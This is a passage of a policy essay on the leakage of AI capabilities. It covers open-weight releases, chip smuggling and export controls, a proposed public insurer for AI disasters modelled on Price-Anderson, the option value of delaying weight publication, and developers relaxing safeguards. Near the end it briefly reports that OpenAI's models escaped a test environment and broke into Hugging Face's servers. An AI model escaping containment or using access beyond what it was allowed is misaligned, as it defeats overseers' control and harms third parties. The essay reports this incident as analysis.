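The November threshold has the same problem as the compute thresholds in AI laws. A training run that needs ten times the threshold today would fit under it in about two years if requirements fall by a factor of three a year, and in one year if they fall by a factor of ten. A company might get under the threshold sooner by splitting the work among several data centres that each stay below it. Barnett treats such distributed training as one of the main threats to controls on computing.

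The lower rows of the table are probably too pessimistic for regulators. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both save more computing in large training runs than in small ones. If so, a developer with few chips would have gained much less than the average. This makes three-year forecasts for small developers very uncertain, though it does not reverse the trend.

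Running a model of a given ability gets cheaper even faster. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to a Stanford report cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Prices also reflect competition between providers, so the hardware requirement may have fallen less. But smaller models do catch up with larger ones. On 23 November, four months after K3 came out, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. A model with 750 billion parameters needs roughly a quarter of K3's memory.

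Chip controls may even speed this up. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit the computing available to Chinese companies, but argues that laboratories respond by finding more efficient methods. DeepSeek, for example, developed highly competitive models despite the controls. An article in Just Security similarly argues that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. That time is still useful if defenders use it to fix software.

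### Do restrictions push use out of sight?

Gomes argues that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative moves its use to places where nobody is watching. People who cannot use an approved service turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or models on their own machines. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup Not an Overhaul* similarly argues that broad export controls may encourage companies to move between jurisdictions and make it harder to see where models go.

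There is good evidence of smuggling. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the price implied by 快刀青衣's figures, that would buy about 4,300 chips, which could run more than 60 installations of K3 but are less than half of Barnett's minimum for training a leading model. Smuggling on this scale undermines controls on running models much more than controls on training them.

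Gomes also cites weaker evidence, including a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that bans push people towards other services, but most of those are presumably hosted models, whose providers can still see the requests.

The objection applies to the November rule in one important way. A Malaysian data centre operator that depends on American chips has a strong reason to answer US officials' questions about its Chinese customers. If those customers move to Huawei chips in China, the United States will know less about what they are training. Whether the rule is worth that loss depends on how much the move slows the customers down.

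Gomes would rather control the chips themselves, for example by building in a way to verify what they are running, and let weights circulate. He also favours supervised cloud services with subsidised access, which would give legitimate users less reason to look elsewhere. Both ideas are sensible for new equipment, but millions of existing chips lack built-in verification, and an attacker would choose those.

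### Developers who keep their best weights

A developer can avoid the problem of public weights by not publishing them, and several leading companies already keep their best models closed. 张 reports that 133 organisations had signed an open letter supporting open-weight models by 28 July 2026. The signatories included OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Signing did not commit them to publishing their strongest models. OpenAI released its first open-weight models since 2019 in the year before the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but it offers GPT-5.6 Sol only as a hosted model.

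Developers have a commercial reason to withhold their models' weights. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a widespread fear that cheap open-weight models close to the frontier would destroy the leading laboratories' profit margins. Publishing weights also lets hosting companies sell a model in competition with its own developer. Moonshot published K3 anyway, but its licence imposes extra terms on hosting services above a certain size. It also released only the full model, whereas DeepSeek released smaller versions alongside R1 in 2025, some of which could run on a single Mac mini.

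According to the CNAS article *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a wider retreat would make shutdowns like the one in June a greater risk for countries that want AI they can run without foreign suppliers.

A retreat in China would have the biggest effect on what the public can download, because K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both come from Chinese companies. According to *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs after Kimi K3* (Yang, 2026), Beijing was considering tighter export controls on AI and chip technology in July. If those controls covered model weights, they could keep the next Chinese model off the internet, which no American chip rule can do. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

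## Proposals for a public insurer of AI disasters

Mehta found no AI equivalent of a central bank that lends during a financial panic. The closest proposal is a public insurer, which would charge AI developers a fee and pay for disasters too large for private insurers. Most versions borrow from the American scheme for nuclear accidents.

### Developers who could not pay

A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion trains a model with a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, but the owners' expected loss is at most $50 million, because the company would go bankrupt before it had paid everyone. Such a company, which lawyers call judgment-proof, therefore has too little reason to spend money on safety.

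Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that any company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, but start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. It was less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, because they would have had to raise money from investors just after a disaster. Trout used figures from mid-2025, so his assessment of the fastest-growing companies is out of date, but a large enough disaster would bankrupt any of these developers.

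The question has become more pressing since the Trump administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects this to cause conflicts over who pays.

### Trout's proposal

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly. Anyone training a model above a compute threshold would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The threshold would measure effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms, so it would go out of date more slowly than the fixed thresholds in AI laws.

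To set a fee that reflects the risk, a government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and surveyed experts would estimate how likely it was. In the simplest version, a one in 1,000 chance of a $50 billion disaster adds $50 million to the fee. If the true chance is one in 100, it should add $500 million, but there are no past AI disasters to show which figure is right.

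The experts would include the developers, who know most about their models but want a low fee. Trout therefore proposes paying the experts using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put the risk above 1% and the group expected only 15% to do so, those 30% earn a bonus. In theory, experts who expect most of the others to answer honestly earn the most by doing the same. Collusion would undermine the method, so Trout proposes heavy fines for it and a panel made up mostly of independent experts. The insurer could also ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

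The fees would help pay for safety research, with larger public grants for projects that several developers support. Under the usual matching formula, a project that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets another $12 million of public money, while one that receives $4 million from a single developer gets none. This favours research that helps the whole industry, which no single company has much reason to fund.

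### How the nuclear scheme pays

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would not fully cover nuclear power, and has extended it to 2065. The owner of a reactor takes on all liability to the public for an accident there and gives up most legal defences if the release is severe. Victims therefore don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. The current amounts come from NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

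| Who pays | Most they would pay | Share of a $10 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers of the site | $500 million | $500 million |
| Owners of all 95 covered reactors | About $15 billion, or $15.8 billion with a surcharge | $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor |
| The government, if Congress agrees | No set amount | Nothing |

The private cover is cheap, averaging about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. Owners owe their contributions only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting $100 million per reactor would take just over four years.

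No American nuclear accident has yet exceeded the private cover. The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families, and eventually spent about $71 million. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. A similar American accident, with releases from three reactors, would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest, and the Act doesn't specify a source of funds.

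In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) sketch an AI version in which payment would follow the same order, with private insurers and the AI industry bearing the first losses and the government covering the excess. The industry's share could come from a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) argues that a mutual would also enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research, because its members would have their own money at stake. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors. To match the $15 billion that 95 reactors could provide, five developers would each have to promise $3 billion.

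AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which could bring in outside money. Investors put up cash, earn a high return, and lose some or all of it if a defined disaster happens. Trout and colleagues expect the bonds to be expensive and note that someone would still have to assess the risk before selling them.

The government could demand security measures, disclosure and fees in return for promising to cover losses from AI disasters. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of models, which no private assessor could produce.

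CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends collecting data on AI incidents before preparing a backstop of this kind, so that Congress knows what it is covering. That order makes sense, though data on small incidents may be a poor guide to the largest ones. Several of these proposals come from interested parties. Trout and Dattani work for a company that sells AI insurance, and CSIS received funding from Fathom, a non-profit, and also recommends Fathom's plan for licensed AI auditors.

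### What private insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Most business insurance policies predate generative AI and don't mention it, so insurers may owe money for AI losses that they never priced. Many are now trying to exclude these losses. Standard wording for AI exclusions took effect in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers have applied to use such exclusions. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests, CSIS reports. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could remove a customer's cover because of an accusation alone. Some insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

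In October the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Some insurers have begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI, usually with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle a single copyright case.

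The main obstacle to higher limits is that many losses could happen at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million this year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, or $10 million, and set its prices accordingly. If all the customers use the same AI model and only a defect in that model can cause the loss, there will probably be no claims, but there is a one in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion bill. The average cost is the same in both cases, but only the first is safe to insure. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments.

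The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry is exaggerated. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop, as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about ordinary losses. The gap in coverage is much wider for catastrophes because, as Trout points out, existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure.

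### Lending in a panic and paying after a disaster

A lender of last resort can prevent a loss. A bank that can borrow against its sound loans during a run doesn't have to sell them cheaply, and the central bank later gets its money back.

An insurer of last resort pays after the harm has happened. If an attacker uses an AI model to do $10 billion of damage to hospitals, a public insurer can move the cost from the hospitals to developers or taxpayers without reducing the total. The payout can cover rebuilding computer systems, but it cannot bring back patients who died while the systems were down or withdraw the attacker's copy of the model.

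A public insurer could still prevent some of the economic damage that follows a disaster. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which deaths and destroyed property account for only $56 billion. They attribute much of the rest to fear. Insurers also began to exclude terrorism, which grounded airlines and stopped building projects whose lenders required cover. A standing promise to cover the largest AI losses might stop insurers from withdrawing in the same way. This part of the proposal most resembles emergency lending, but it addresses panic among insurers rather than the AI model itself.

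Insurance can also make a disaster less likely if the fee rewards precautions. But Trout acknowledges that if a disaster threatened human survival, the government could not pay either. The fee would then be a tax on dangerous training and would not provide real insurance.

### When nobody solvent is responsible

The nuclear scheme depends on knowing who owes the money. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all on known sites and under one regulator. Unlike AI models, reactors cannot be downloaded. Trout says his own scheme needs liability to fall on a few well-resourced, well-informed companies.

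Leakage breaks that condition. Suppose a stranger removes the safeguards from a copy of GLM-5.3, and a criminal uses that copy to attack an American hospital. The criminal is hard to find and probably can't pay, and the stranger may be anonymous. The model's developer, Z.ai, is in China, outside the scheme, and has never paid a fee into it.

Suppose that AI models do $100 million of harm a year, $60 million through models hosted by covered developers and $40 million through modified public models. If the insurer pays only for the harm covered developers cause, the victims of the other $40 million get nothing. If it pays every victim and charges covered developers for all of it, their fees rise by two-thirds, and the increase gives nobody a reason to make the public models safer. Higher fees also make the developers' services more expensive, which pushes customers towards models outside the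 scheme. Taxpayers could pay the $40 million instead, but the scheme would then be disaster relief for that share of the harm.

An advance fee would work better on an American company that plans to publish a model's weights. Before Amazon released a model's weights, for example, the government could estimate the harm from all later copies and charge Amazon for it. A company that kept its weights on well-guarded servers would pay less. The fee would discourage leakage from developers the government can regulate, but it might also leave more of the open-weight market to developers beyond its reach.

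Another option is to insure the victims. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) wants a separate federal reinsurance programme to share cyber insurers' largest losses. The existing terrorism scheme covers a cyberattack only if the government certifies it as terrorism. A hospital with ordinary cyber insurance could claim no matter which model the attacker used, so this kind of backstop would still work if capabilities leaked. Its insurer could also require it to install security fixes quickly, the step where Glasswing's head start often stalled. But developers would no longer pay more for building more dangerous models.

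### Whether public insurance subsidises risk

Critics of Price-Anderson say its liability limit spares the nuclear industry the full cost of its worst accidents. An AI scheme could do the same for developers, and cheap cover would encourage them to take more risk. Trout and colleagues describe the American terrorism programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

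Trout replies that the subsidy already exists. Developers have free cover because a government can't credibly promise to ignore the victims of a major disaster or let a critical industry fail. Charging them for it would make them more careful.

This is a good argument if the fee is roughly right. The government's fee for nuclear plants was a poor model because it depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an owner could not reduce it by running the plant more safely. Trout and colleagues report that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net profit, but as with the money market guarantee of 2008, a profit in years without a disaster is little evidence that the fee was high enough. Suppose a public insurer collects $50 million a year to cover a one in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. It is charging half the expected loss, but it still has about a 90% chance of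 making a profit every year for a century.

Better estimates of the most severe AI risks would help. The federal government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) calls for the same exercise for these AI risks.

Supporters also expect insurers to inspect developers, since insurers lose money when their customers are careless. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked little about security, and routinely reimbursed ransoms. Trout would avoid this competition by having one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, cover the few largest developers for catastrophes only. He would also bar developers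 from meeting the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary, an arrangement that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored.

A public insurer would probably inspect developers more strictly than insurers in an open market would. This would make the developers it covers safer, but its inspectors would still have no access to a modified model on a private machine.

### Public support for AI companies' finances

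The phrase "insurer of last resort" has also come up in a separate debate about the cost of building AI infrastructure. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the government's role in AI in similar terms in late 2025, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested government guarantees for those costs and then publicly retracted the idea.

A loan guarantee pays a company's lenders if the company can't, but it gives nothing to a hospital that the company's model has harmed. A developer whose models had never hurt anyone could go bankrupt because its data centres cost too much, and a very profitable developer could cause a disaster. Emergency lending might save a sound AI company that could not renew its debts in a market panic, as it saved financial firms in 2008, but the company's models would be just as dangerous afterwards.

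## Whether leakage is worse or more tolerable in AI than in finance

The finance and AI cases differ on all four questions. The last two rows of the table also show who gained from each leak and how visible it was.

| | Conduits, 2007 | Money market funds, 2008 | Fable 5, June 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Chips rented abroad, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What moved outside the rules | Legal ownership of loans | Cash that banks might have held as deposits | Some of the model's answers | A complete model | The use of chips |
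| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, as debts fall due | Yes, by tightening the funds' rules | Yes, except for answers already given | No | Yes for a rental, no for a chip already sold |
| Who can limit the damage? | Sponsoring banks, then governments | Parent companies, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve | Anthropic and the Commerce Department | People who fix software and people who install the fixes | Data centres and chip suppliers |
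| How does harm spread? | Through guarantees, back to the banks | Through withdrawals and a shortage of short-term credit | Through misuse by customers | Through misuse by anyone with a copy | Through the models that customers train or run |
| Who gained? | Banks short of capital | Investors seeking higher returns, and the firms they lent to | Attackers who got past the safeguards | Businesses, researchers, defenders and attackers | Chinese developers and foreign data centres |
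| How visible was it? | The amounts were known, the risk mostly overlooked | Highly visible | Anthropic kept records for 30 days | The release was public, but private use is invisible | Large data centres are easy to find, smuggled chips are not |

A bank that set up a conduit got much of the benefit and, because it had guaranteed the conduit, bore most of the losses. GLM-5.3 benefits far more people, but its misuse can hurt people who have never used it.

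### The case that leakage is worse in AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for nonproliferation, which means keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They call dangerous model weights "irreversibly proliferated" once the weights become public, because nobody can get them back.

They also doubt that anyone could mount a rescue. A pathogen keeps copying itself while scientists look for a treatment. Hackers who burned out the transformers in a power grid could leave a region waiting years for replacements. A central bank can create money within hours, but nobody can produce vaccines or transformers that fast.

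A single bad user of a leaked AI capability might be enough to cause serious harm. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could make a similar group far more dangerous.

The number of people with access matters a great deal. Suppose 100,000 people have a model that could help someone start an epidemic, and each has a one in a million chance of doing so each year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% a year. If only 1,000 vetted researchers had the model, and each posed the same risk, the chance would be about 0.1%. The financial system can usually survive one reckless lender in 100,000, because the lender mostly loses its own investors' money.

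Bank supervisors worry most about the largest institutions, but Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing model weights that could help people build weapons of mass destruction may be much worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to make bioweapons.

Nobody has yet caused a catastrophe with an open-weight model. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of safety, because developers test so unevenly that people may discover a dangerous ability only after release. That possibility is a good reason to test models before release, but it does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

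Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track advanced chips, that companies guard their weights and methods better, and that hosted models have stronger safeguards and checks on customers. Some of the chip proposals would restore a kind of recall. Chips could report their approximate location and stop working if someone moved them to the wrong country, or they could need regular authorisation to keep running. Hendrycks and colleagues think firmware updates could add these features without a new chip design.

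Some people want governments to treat AI chips like enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* agrees about the danger but concludes that an approach based on nuclear verification is no longer sufficient. Capable models can now run on local hardware, so someone could use one to plan a chemical or biological weapon without anyone noticing.

### When to delay a step that nobody can undo

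Economists have a precise argument for taking extra care with irreversible decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied projects that might permanently damage the environment and concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such activity to some extent.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the reasoning with the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. A government that clears the forest now can never get the original back, but if it waits, it can find out what the forest is worth and still clear it later.

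Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice. Suppose publication brings 100 units of benefit, or 90 if the developer waits six months. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that misuse will do 20 units of harm and a 20% chance that it will do 300.

| | If harm is 20 | If harm is 300 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 80 | −200 | 24 |
| Wait six months, learn nothing, then publish | 70 | −210 | 14 |
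| Wait six months, learn how harmful the model is, then decide | 70 | 0, because the developer keeps the weights private | 56 |

Publishing now is worth 24, and waiting to learn more is worth 56. The difference of 32 is the quasi-option value, as the OECD defines it. A simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves this out and favours publishing now, because 24 is more than zero.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares the two ways of waiting instead. That gives 42, the value of the information alone, and the difference of 10 is the benefit that the developer loses by waiting. Fisher shows that this value can never be negative:

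average of max(A, B) ≥ max(average of A, average of B)

A is the result of publishing, and B is the result of not publishing. Someone who knows the facts can choose the better result in each case, so on average they do at least as well as someone who must make the same choice in every case. The argument does not depend on risk aversion.

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports delaying the publication of weights much more than delaying the release of a hosted model. A provider can offer a hosted model now and switch it off if tests go badly, so hosting preserves most of the option to withdraw the model, which publishing the weights would destroy.

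Even for weights, waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to learn. In the second row of the table, a developer who waits six months without testing anything just loses 10.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if the developer controls whether the harm occurs. If a rival will publish an equally dangerous model within six months, the harm will occur anyway and waiting achieves little. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for the first developer to reach a capability, or under an agreement that covers all developers.

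Restrictions can have irreversible costs too. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where money spent on control may be unrecoverable, but so is the warming that happens during a delay. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) warns that emergency controls on AI would permanently expand government power over what people can build and publish. But one of its examples suggests that such controls are easier to reverse than a release of weights. Court rulings and later administrations rolled back US limits on exporting encryption software.

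The quasi-option value may also matter less than the basic estimates of harm and benefit. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which allowing for it justified more conservation, but valuing the forests properly mattered considerably more. An AI developer whose estimate of harm is wrong by a factor of ten will probably make a bad decision with or without Arrow and Fisher's correction.

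### The case that leakage is more tolerable in AI

No chain of debts connects the users of a leaked model. If a criminal uses GLM-5.3 against one hospital, other hospitals do not lose their funding, whereas the Reserve fund's loss in 2008 led investors to withdraw money from other funds too.

Failures can spread without debts, though. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than people can safeguard against the risks. Utilities that rely on the same model could all fail at once. Leakage has a mixed effect on this danger, which comes from dependence on AI. A utility that runs its own copy of an open-weight model is safe from a provider's outage, but it shares any flaw in the model with everyone else who has a copy.

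AI leaks also tend to come with advance warning. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the lag before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that terrorists will try to misuse AI and that one attack could be catastrophic, but she thinks trying to keep the capability from them indefinitely is the wrong response.

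Her reasoning depends on what a government wants to control. It can watch the most advanced models by concentrating on a few companies with huge data centres, but stopping anyone from having a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, gets harder every year because that ability gets cheaper to reproduce.

Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could track large stocks. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

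Toner would use the buffer to prepare. For software, that means helping critical infrastructure operators change their security practices, and putting new AI defences into widely used products before attackers have equivalent models. For biology, her examples include screening synthetic DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these as illustrations.

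Defenders can also use AI capabilities that escape regulation, whereas conduits gave bank supervisors nothing comparable to use. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that billions of devices need protection that a $200-a-month subscription to a leading model cannot provide. Cheap local models could detect phishing and review security logs on a much larger scale.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have far outperformed people for years and that anyone can download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, and the tools became a standard part of defence. This precedent is encouraging, but those tools only found flaws, whereas GLM-5.3 can also write exploits.

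Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want AI policy to give a central place to resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence today. Better security in hospitals, unlike a control on models, helps regardless of which model an attacker uses.

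### How each side answers the other

Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that some defences take longer to put in place than any likely buffer allows. Operators of critical infrastructure may leave software unpatched for years or even decades because they can't interrupt a service, they depend on old software for compatibility, or the company that wrote it has gone out of business. Defenders also have to deal with every flaw, since an attacker needs only one that they missed.

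The buffer has also shrunk. Toner described open equivalents of leading models arriving "after a lag of months or years", but for hacking the lag is now several months. She acknowledges that a buffer might be too short, or that someone might find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Both have partly happened, since Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training a base model whose weights were already public.

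Kapoor and colleagues think that human and organisational change, more than AI capability, sets the pace at which AI transforms society. Their own view is reassuring about sudden mass unemployment but worrying about defence, because hospitals, schools and power companies are among the organisations that have to change. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can skip this slow process. They also describe the US government's record on resilience as poor, and blame its difficulty in passing laws and coordinating agencies. A policy that depends on governments getting much better at ordinary administration may not be ready in time.

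However, Kapoor and Narayanan make a strong argument against relying on nonproliferation. It depends on a single barrier, which a cheaper way to train models could break all at once. The damage would be much greater if governments had neglected other defences in the meantime. Even if the barrier held for a while, Kapoor and Narayanan think it could delay general access by only a few months.

The two sides disagree less about chips than they seem to. Toner thinks export controls cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but could limit how many companies and states train leading models. She also supports modest delays that lengthen the buffer. She suspects many advocates of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, seem to want to keep dangerous capabilities from rogue actors indefinitely.

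They differ more on whether to ban a dangerous model that is already public. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks bans can work because most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and US law can reach both. He compares this to gun control, which he says has improved public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

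The comparison works for harms that grow with the number of users. If a ban stops 90% of fraudsters from using a model, it may prevent most of the fraud. The comparison works less well for the epidemic in the earlier example. If a ban cut the number of people with the model from 100,000 to 10,000, the yearly chance of an attack would fall from 10% to 1% if those who kept it were no more dangerous than the rest. But people who take the trouble to evade a ban are probably more dangerous.

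Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that downloaded models have no "kill switch" but opposes an American ban, which he thinks would leave the rest of the world using riskier Chinese models. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers that produce capable open-weight models meeting safety standards. The funding would help if users chose the safer models, but attackers could still choose more dangerous ones, so it would reduce accidents and casual misuse more than deliberate attacks.

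### Whether AI has its own kind of run

AI companies could drop their safeguards one after another, much as depositors withdraw their money in a bank run. Suppose five companies offer models that can write exploits, and all five block hackers. If one company stops, hackers can use its model instead. The safeguards at the other four now prevent much less harm, but they still cost money and annoy customers.

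Developers have allowed for leakage in their own policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025, on the grounds that the company would then add little to the total risk.

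That may not hold for all the companies together, even if it holds for each one separately. If ten companies relax their safeguards and each increases the risk of an attack by 1%, the total risk rises by about 10%. A company that checks only its own effect would see no meaningful increase.

Under these clauses, OpenAI or Anthropic could weaken its safeguards only after another developer had done so, and an open-weight developer could easily be the first. GLM-5.3 has serious hacking ability and weak safeguards, so it comes fairly close to the situation OpenAI's clause described.

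In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites this incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company responded by strengthening its monitoring and security.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so its clause on rivals may change. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed. A competitor without it could do the same work with about one-sixth less computing, the kind of saving that might start a run.

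A run on safeguards would probably be slower than a bank run and easier to reverse. A company that hosts its model can restore safeguards within days, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's new classifier, while a failed bank may never win its depositors back. But if a company responded to a rival by publishing its own weights, the change would be permanent.

A legal minimum for every developer's safeguards could serve the same purpose as deposit insurance, because no company could then gain by weakening its safeguards below that level. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which would benefit if its rivals had to bear the same costs. An American minimum would do little to restrain a developer in China that gives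 away its model weights.

### How much a recall is worth

A simple model with invented numbers shows where the lack of a recall matters most. Suppose that defenders start to adapt on the day a restricted AI model appears, and that attackers with the same capability could do less harm each month as a result. After t months, the monthly harm they could do is:

h × exp(−t/T)

Here h is the monthly harm before anyone has adapted, and T is the adaptation time. After T months, the monthly harm has fallen to about 37% of h. Attackers get the capability after L months, which is the defenders' head start. All the harm from then on adds up to:

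total harm = h × T × exp(−L/T)

If a recall ends all use D months after the leak, the total is multiplied by 1 − exp(−D/T). With h = 100 and L = 6 months, the results are:

| | Fast adaptation (T = 12 months) | Slow adaptation (T = 120 months) |
|---|---|---|
| No recall | 728 | 11,400 |
| Recall 18 days after the leak | 35 | 57 |
| No recall, but a head start of 12 months | 441 | 10,900 |
| No recall, but defenders adapt twice as fast | 221 | 5,400 |

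With a quick recall, it hardly matters if defence adapts slowly, because the leak ends before the difference can build up. Without one, the total is about 16 times as high when defence adapts slowly as when it adapts quickly. Irreversibility therefore adds about 700 to the total when defence adapts quickly (first column) and more than 11,000 when it adapts slowly (second column).

The last two rows bear on the dispute between nonproliferation and resilience. Doubling the head start cuts the total by 39% when adaptation is fast but by only 5% when it is slow. Making defenders twice as fast cuts it by more than half in both cases. If nobody can recall a model, a government with slow defences should care more about speeding them up than about extending the head start by a few months. Keeping the capability private for decades would also work, but Toner gives good reasons to doubt that anyone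 could, as do Kapoor and Narayanan.

For a rough comparison with finance in the same units, suppose a panic does 1,000 units of harm in a month, ten times as much as the AI leak could, before a central bank stops it. That is more harm than the leak does in total if defence adapts quickly, but less than a tenth of what it does if defence adapts slowly. Leakage in AI can therefore be more or less tolerable than in finance depending on how fast defence adapts, even if the leak's head start and monthly harm stay the same.

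The model makes several strong assumptions:

- Defenders work at a steady pace. In practice a leak might frighten them into moving faster, or they might do little until it happened.
- The number of attackers does not grow. If more people learn to use the leaked model, monthly harm could rise for a while before it falls.
- The capability does not improve. Someone who trains the leaked model further could set the defenders back.
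- A recall is complete, so it could apply to a hosted model but not to public weights.
- Only harm counts. The benefits of an open-weight model to its legitimate users appear nowhere in the total.

For a rare disaster, h can be treated as a probability. If the starting risk is 0.1% a month, the chance that a disaster ever happens is about 0.7% when T is 12 months and 11% when T is 120 months. A recall after 18 days would reduce the 11% to about 0.06%.

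### Software flaws

Adaptation time varies across software. Firefox and Chrome, for example, update themselves every week. If defenders had fixed most of the existing flaws in a browser with a T of one month, a six-month head start would leave a total harm of about 0.2. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat Chrome as an exception to their pessimism, because frequent updates make it more resilient.

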